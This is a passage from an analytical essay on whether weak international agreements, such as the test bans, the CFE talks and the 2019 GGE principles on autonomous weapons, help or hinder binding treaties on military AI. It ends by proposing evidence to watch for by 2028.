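Another set of talks helps separate the effect of contact between diplomats from that of politics. NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating force reductions in central Europe in 1973. Their diplomats met for about 16 years, long enough to learn each other's terms and habits, but did not agree on any reductions. The CFE talks opened in March 1989, as Soviet policy was changing and shortly before the revolutions in eastern Europe, and finished in 20 months.

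Darilek finds "no clear, direct connection" between the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements and the CFE Treaty, and links the cuts in forces to the political revolutions. But he also thinks the early agreements helped prepare for the treaty, and finds it hard to imagine the cuts coming first. These judgements can both be right, because the early agreements probably didn't make Gorbachev willing to cut Soviet forces, but they did give governments tested procedures to use once he was.

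The CFE Treaty negotiations in Europe also complicate a common assumption about AI, that states will accept rules on how they use weapons more readily than cuts in the weapons themselves. NATO wanted the treaty to restrict large exercises and the removal of tanks from storage, but negotiators dropped those measures. According to Darilek, officials preferred reducing their forces to accepting restrictions on how they could use them. The progress also proved reversible, as Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

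### The test bans

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests in the late 1950s and early 1960s but could not agree on inspections. In August 1963, they and Britain settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. John F. Kennedy called the treaty "an important first step", according to the Arms Control Association. *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the parties also endorsed the goal of ending all nuclear test explosions "for all time".

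The next steps took much longer. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A comprehensive ban opened for signature only in 1996 and has never entered into force. Meanwhile, testing moved underground. *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (Gerber, 2023) notes that underground testing increased after 1963. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty signed that year.

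Political relations improved before both main agreements. The 1963 treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments into seeking better relations. By the time negotiations on the comprehensive ban began in 1994, the Cold War was over and the United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the 1963 treaty laid the groundwork for the comprehensive ban. It may have done so by establishing the goal, but the two treaties are 33 years apart, so their sequence is weak evidence that one produced the other.

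The 1963 treaty may have slowed progress toward a comprehensive test ban. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, public fear of radioactive fallout had created the pressure for negotiations. A study of baby teeth especially alarmed people because it found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions. Underground tests released far less fallout, so families had less reason to protest them. But even at its strongest, before 1963, public pressure had not been enough to win a comprehensive ban. The limited treaty probably reduced the pressure for a full ban but did not, in all likelihood, prevent one. It also protected people from fallout in the meantime.

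### Do weak agreements replace strong ones?

Critics of voluntary AI commitments worry about the same loss of pressure. A government that signs a weak commitment can say it has acted, and its diplomats can then spend years working out the details while its army buys the weapons. After the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years" (quoted by Løvold).

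The eleven guiding principles that the GGE adopted in 2019, and that the CCW's parties endorsed that November, allow a partial test of this view. They include statements that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that accountability cannot pass to machines. *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, argued that several of the principles added nothing, since no state had claimed, for example, that the law didn't apply. France and Germany had promised to work for a political declaration, and they presented the principles as one without changing the content. Article 36 thought this let them argue that they had kept their promise.

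The years that followed partly support the critics. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the GGE aimed to agree by 2021 on how to address the problems of autonomous weapons. Nearly every state wanted 30 days of meetings over the next two years, but Russia insisted on 20. Campaigners and some delegations suggested moving to another forum if the GGE made no major progress by 2021. The deadline passed without a treaty mandate, and states kept working in the CCW. In *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024), Stop Killer Robots complained that governments cited a new draft as progress although nothing required them to adopt it.

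It is much harder to show that the principles caused the delay. Russia, the United States and Israel were already arguing in 2019 that existing law was enough, so they did not need the principles as an excuse. France and Germany are a better test, because Article 36 accused them specifically. In 2019 both wanted a non-binding declaration. By November 2026 France wanted a document with some binding parts, and Germany wanted an international instrument that might be binding. If the principles had satisfied them, we would expect their positions to have stayed the same or weakened.

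There is also modest evidence that easier agreements lead to harder ones. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the United States got the stand-alone phrase "human control" removed from the 2019 report, but the September 2026 report affirms the need for human control and judgement. The 2019 language on accountability and responsible command also reappears in 2026. Negotiators clearly built on the 2019 principles, but over seven years they changed the wording more than the substance.

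Both arguments can also be right, over different periods. Suppose that without a weak agreement, a binding treaty has a 5% chance of success each year. A weak agreement lowers that to 2% for three years by relieving pressure, then raises it to 8% because negotiators have better texts and contacts. After five years, the chance that a treaty exists is about 23% without the weak agreement and 20% with it. After ten years, it is 40% without it and 47% with it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how judging a weak agreement early can mislead. They also leave out the risk that armies will come to depend on AI weapons during the first three years, when a treaty is less likely.

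### What to look for by 2028

The GGE will probably produce some kind of text by its 2028 deadline, which both arguments would predict. Other results would be more informative.

| Subject | Would support the stepping-stone view | Would support the substitution view |
|---|---|---|
| The GGE's text | Specific limits that make at least one army change a weapon or its rules | A restatement of existing law and national policies |
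| Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea | More of them back a binding protocol, using the agreed text as a basis | They cite the text as a reason not to need a treaty |
| The US–China incident channel | Officials use it, then agree on a rule of conduct, for example for uncrewed boats | Neither side defines an incident, but both cite the talks when refusing limits |
| The nuclear pledge | Governments specify what a person must do before a launch, or more states join | Governments repeat the 2024 sentence |

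A Russian or American veto in 2028 would provide little evidence about whether easier agreements replace harder ones, because both governments already oppose binding rules. The decisions of undecided governments would be better evidence, especially if their officials explain in public or in leaked documents why they did or didn't support a treaty.

Changes in political relations could also make the evidence misleading, as they can in the European case. If Washington and Beijing become much friendlier and then agree on rules for uncrewed boats, better relations may explain the rules better than the incident channel does. An agreement reached while relations stayed poor would be stronger evidence that small steps lead to larger ones. If relations improved and no further agreement followed the channel, that would be evidence against the idea.

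Measuring the depth of any 2028 agreement will also require a record of what armies planned to do before it. Researchers could start now by listing the autonomous weapons each major army plans to buy, the time and area limits it already applies, and the approvals it requires. Without that record, a government could adopt a rule in 2027 for its own reasons, sign an agreement containing the same rule in 2028, and present the rule as a concession.
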